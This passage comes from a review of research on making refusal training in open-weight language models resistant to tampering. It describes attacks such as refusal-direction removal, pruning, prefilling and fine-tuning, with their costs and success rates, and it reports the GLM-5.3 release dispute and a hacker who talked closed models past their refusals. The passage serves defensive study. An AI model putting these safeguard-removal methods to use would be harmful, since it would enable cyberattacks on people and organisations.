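The first-few-words account suggests two remedies. One is to limit how much fine-tuning can change the opening words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that this made refusal more persistent. Like adding safety examples to the data, it helps mainly when a company runs the fine-tuning itself. The other remedy is to extend the effect of refusal training further into the answer. Across three models, the training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total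 as a standard method. Between positions 20 and 100 in the answer, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This should help when an answer starts badly, but further training can change later words too.

### Spreading refusal through the network

Coalson and Hong tried to give models several independent ways to refuse, so that if one failed, the others would still work. They call this "fail-closed" refusal. Their method finds a direction that the model needs for refusal, disables it, and trains the model to refuse without it. Each later round also disables all the directions found earlier, so the model cannot rely on them.

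They tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against six kinds of prompt attack. With the defence, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with about 28% for the undefended models and 2.1% to 11.1% for four other defences. The difference from the best of these four could be due to chance. On four of the models, they also removed refusal directions, recomputing them for each defended model. The success rate then averaged 2.5% with the defence and about 75% without it.

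Removing weights also did more damage to models trained with this method, which generally lost about 19% of their accuracy before the attack success rate passed 85%. Results were less consistent when the tester supplied the start of a compliant answer. The average success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but for Llama 3 8B it stayed above 83%. The models also became more cautious. On 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, the average share they answered fell from about 92% to 80%.

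Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, worked with whole units of the network instead of directions. They identified the units most important for refusal and switched them off in stages while training the model to prefer safe answers. At the end they switched the units back on, so that the model had both its old and new means of refusing. The table compares the models before and after this training. The first two result columns show StrongREJECT scores, and the last shows the average success rate of ten prompt attacks.

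| Model | After pruning | After removing a direction | Prompt attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% |

The pruning attack ran for five rounds, and the score is based on the most harmful answer to each request from any round. Running 15 rounds raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. MMLU scores changed by −3.2 to +0.7 points.

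A control experiment on Gemma-2-2B tested whether extra safety training alone could explain the gain. The same training left the pruning score at 0.52 with no units switched off and at 0.50 with random units switched off, compared with 0.23 for the full method. The gain therefore depends on which units are switched off during training. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not directly measure how widely refusal had spread, and they acknowledge that methods for finding the relevant units are imperfect.

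Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, took another approach, which was to make the refusal direction harder to find. An attacker estimates it from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. INSEP trains the model to reduce this difference while keeping its refusals and its normal answers. It measures the separation along the estimated direction as

d = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

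If the averages are 5 and 1 and each variance is 1, d is 8. If training moves the averages to 3.2 and 2.8, d falls to 0.08, and the estimated direction barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

The researchers compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the five attacks edited the weights to remove refusal, and the fifth supplied the start of a compliant answer. They scored each defence by multiplying three numbers: one minus the average harm score, the worst of three measures of answer quality, and the share of the original MMLU score that the model kept. The quality measures were coherence, relevance to the question, and how rarely the model refused harmless requests.

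INSEP averaged 0.799 on this combined score, compared with 0.563 for the next best defence and 0.469 for the undefended models. Every defence except INSEP did worse than no defence on at least one model. Some of the lowest harm scores came from broken models. One defence cut the harm score to 0.003 on Llama-3.2-1B, but the model then refused 86% of harmless test requests. Another reached 0.007 on Gemma-2-2B, but only 17% of that model's answers addressed the question.

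The comparison probably favours INSEP somewhat. Its developers ran the tests and used the other defences at their default settings. A search for better settings raised some scores by up to 0.32. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the best competing score from 0.607 to 0.763, compared with INSEP's 0.864. The attackers' prompts also largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction by optimising against the defended model.

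Neither Dashtbani and Dmitrienko nor Brugere and colleagues tested harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat. Someone who downloads a model can use either kind of attack, and the freezing test gives reason to doubt that protection against one will carry over to the other. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) also found, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, that defences built against fine-tuning can fail against other simple methods. In the INSEP comparison, the fine-tuning defence Booster averaged 0.474, almost the same as no defence.

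## What tests and released models show about open weights

A company that hosts a model can use other safeguards as well as refusal training. It can screen requests, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, and replace or withdraw the model. In April 2025, after outside testers found that an updated GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. Even if OpenAI stopped offering the files, it could not delete the copies people already had.

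A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch the filters off. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it reaches every user, and its fragility therefore matters for release policy. Lermen and colleagues removed most refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 and concluded that every assessment of a weight release should cover the risk of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and that a defence can therefore only make this hard enough to deter people.

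### Testing what a model can do without its refusals

A developer can assume that someone will remove a model's refusals, and test what the model can do without them. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then comparing the results with other models. The fine-tuned versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the "High" capability level on the company's risk scale. They may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but they did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

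This test is appealing because it doesn't depend on how durable refusal is. Losing refusals matters less if the model is of little use for a serious attack even after determined fine-tuning, but a high refusal rate in the original version offers little protection if the fine-tuned model is of real use.

OpenAI tested the model with the techniques it had in 2025, but the weights stay public, and someone may later find better training data or better ways to run the same model. Casper and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a few examples and longer reasoning raised performance well above a model's advertised level. The test therefore estimates the model's capability at release and cannot set an upper limit. Comparing each new model with other open models can also mislead, because if every model is only slightly more capable than the last, each release can look acceptable while the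 total increase becomes large.

Few developers have reported a test like this. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned removing unsafe material from the training data. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported a test of tampering with the weights, and none mentioned a staged release or training for tamper resistance. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it, and the survey stops in October 2025.

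Z.ai, the Chinese company that released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, reported no results for the model on safeguard benchmarks, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI ran its own tests using prompts alone. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without a stated malicious purpose. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed. It calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can also edit them.

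### GLM-5.3 and the dispute over its release

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced the next model, GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave access only to selected security partners in the meantime. The journalists Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch, quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, as saying he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights.

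Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only that training is built into the weights. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that CAISI placed it about four months behind the best American models.

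*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis Anthropic published on 29 September, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own model, Claude, with its safeguards on.

The range covers three techniques, only one of which changed the weights. According to Vonk, Anthropic tried each technique 50 times. The two that did not change the weights succeeded in 64% and 92% of trials, and editing the weights succeeded in all of them. A true success rate of about 94% could still produce 50 successes in 50 trials, so the 92% and 100% results may be closer than they look. The 64% result also shows that the safeguards were already weak against someone who could only prompt the model.

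Editing GLM-5.3's weights cut its refusal rate on a separate set of clearly harmful requests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no loss of accuracy on science questions. The editing took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. The cost is higher than in the experiments on Llama models, but still small for an organised group. An attacker would also have to own or rent data-centre hardware to run GLM-5.3.

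The comparison with Claude partly reflects a difference in access. According to Vonk, an ordinary Claude customer can try only the technique with the 64% success rate, and Claude refused when Anthropic tried it. Anthropic's service blocks the 92% technique, and customers never receive the weights. These restrictions are an advantage of hosting, but they do not show that Claude's refusal training would survive if its weights became public.

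Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if customers and governments see open weights as dangerous. Vonk, who usually argues for running models locally, makes this point and notes that Anthropic described the release as lacking "meaningful safeguards" without mentioning the two-week delay. Both companies' accounts can be true, since Z.ai may have added safeguards that were easy to remove. CAISI does not sell models and had already warned about this kind of removal, but the exact percentages come from Anthropic.

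The two organisations also measured hacking ability differently. Anthropic counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had declined to release widely, succeeded in 56. CAISI gave partial credit, took the best of three attempts, and found a much larger gap between GLM-5.3 and the best American model. On one benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the American model scored 100%. Anthropic's figures suggest GLM-5.3 nearly matched a model from about five months earlier, while CAISI's show how far it was behind the leading American models in September.

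### From compliance to actual harm

Evidence about real attacks is harder to interpret than compliance in a simulation, which has not yet hurt anyone. Axios mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which the attackers used open-source AI agents, according to researchers at the company Dream. That case shows that people use open tools for attacks, but not whether removing refusals made a difference.

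A company that hosts its model can intervene when it notices misuse, but it may not notice. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten requests, and the hacker got past all ten refusals. Uren argues that a model often cannot distinguish criminal hacking from authorised security testing, because the technical work is the same and only the user's intent differs. Uren also argues that governments cannot keep capable models away from criminals and should put more effort into securing computer systems.

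Modified models are easy to find. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Many of these models may be small, outdated or near copies of one another, and the count doesn't show how often people use them or for what. Someone might want a model without refusals to write violent fiction or test the security of their own network. The evidence of harm is clearer for image models, where modified open-weight systems have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

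### Benefits and added risk

Open weights also have benefits that a hosted service cannot fully provide. Users can run a model on their own machines, adapt it to their work and often pay less. Outside researchers can study it directly, as they did in most of the experiments on pruning and refusal directions. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it keeps a few companies from concentrating power.

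Weaker refusals can help defenders. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help. A model that does technical work without checking its purpose would also help an intruder.

Supporters of open release often ask how much risk a new model adds, meaning the expected harm if the developer releases the weights minus the expected harm if it does not. Releasing a chat version trained to refuse harmful requests adds little risk if the developer has already published a similar pretrained model without that training. Even if the chat version's refusals are easy to remove, attackers already have a model without them. They might still gain from the chat version if it writes better answers, as the Llama 3 chat models did in tests by Hossain and colleagues.

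The argument is weaker when the new model can do things that no earlier public model could. In an Anthropic test of 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.2 succeeded at none, GLM-5.3 at four and Mythos Preview at six. Four successes are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that GLM-5.3 added an ability that attackers could not previously download.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. If the gap stays this small, withholding one model may keep its abilities out of public reach for only a few months before another developer publishes a similar model.

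Delaying a wider release by even a few months can be useful. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations that defend important software, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for staged release, provided the early users have time to fix what they find. Z.ai followed a similar plan with a much shorter delay. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT License, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic continued to require registration for their most capable hacking models.

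Casper and colleagues discuss a more technical kind of staging, in which users receive part of a model while the rest stays on the developer's server. The developer keeps some control, but constant data exchange between the two parts slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Casper and colleagues do not favour one policy for every model, because they think releasing some models could enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed could hold back science or concentrate power.

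### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Since refusals are easy to remove, some researchers try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering documents about it out of the pretraining data. An attacker who removes the refusals then also has to train the model on the missing material.

Filtering training data seems to work best for broad scientific subjects. Casper and colleagues found that it could make a model's lack of knowledge more durable, but not simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. It is unclear how to filter out hacking without losing the closely related knowledge that defenders need. Even a model that knows nothing about a subject may answer questions about it when the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper.

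Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second step to filtering. Their method periodically uses some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting that kind of text. An ordinary training step changes the weights θ to

θ − η∇L_keep(θ)

which lowers the loss on the documents that remain. A suppression step changes them to

θ + cη∇L_removed(θ)

which raises the loss on the removed ones. Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, η sets the size of an ordinary step, and c sets the relative strength of suppression.

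The researchers used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, then fine-tuned them on medical articles until the models predicted medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how much text this took, in millions of tokens (words or word fragments).

| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
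|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 | 13.53 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

The loss on general text hardly changed. In the largest model, it was 0.01 higher than without filtering. Filtering made the model worse at medicine and, to a much smaller degree, at biology, the closest subject that the researchers wanted to keep.

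Even after a twentyfold increase, the attack needs only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the largest model. An attacker with a suitable collection of documents could process that much with little compute. As the attack continued, the suppressed model lost its advantage on medical questions over a model trained with a finer filter, which removes individual words instead of whole documents. The increase was larger for larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest model tested used a different suppression strength from the others and is far smaller than GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters.

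In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether filtered models learn slowly because they lack knowledge. Two models can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. The pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) give the same output because both have a product of 1. But a small training step changes the product by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second. The second model therefore starts learning about twice as fast, although it contains no more knowledge than the first.

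One test used two existing models with 6.9 billion parameters, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. After the same amount of fine-tuning on biology questions related to weapons, the filtered model got 58.5% of the training questions right and the unfiltered one 68.9%. Rescaling the filtered model's weights, which left its initial answers unchanged, raised its result to 69.3%. Rescaling could also slow the unfiltered model's learning, so that it needed 225 updates to reach 60% accuracy instead of 125. The filtered model needed 150 without rescaling.

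On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model got 54.0% right, up from 45.3% before rescaling but still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. With only three runs of each, the remaining difference could be due to chance. A fully even comparison would also try to speed up the unfiltered model's learning. The experiment shows that slow learning in one attack is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone, or that another attack would be equally slow. It does not prove that filtering is useless, and Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs.

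The same caution applies to DETER, because Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker the best learning rate and schedule they found, but an attacker could also rescale the weights first. Only tests by other researchers can show how much of the twentyfold advantage would remain.

Earlier defences have usually done poorly in such tests. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best defences in tests by others withstood only several hundred training steps. The units are not quite comparable, since one step usually covers several examples. But even a defence that withstands thousands of steps might add only a few minutes and tens of dollars to an attack.
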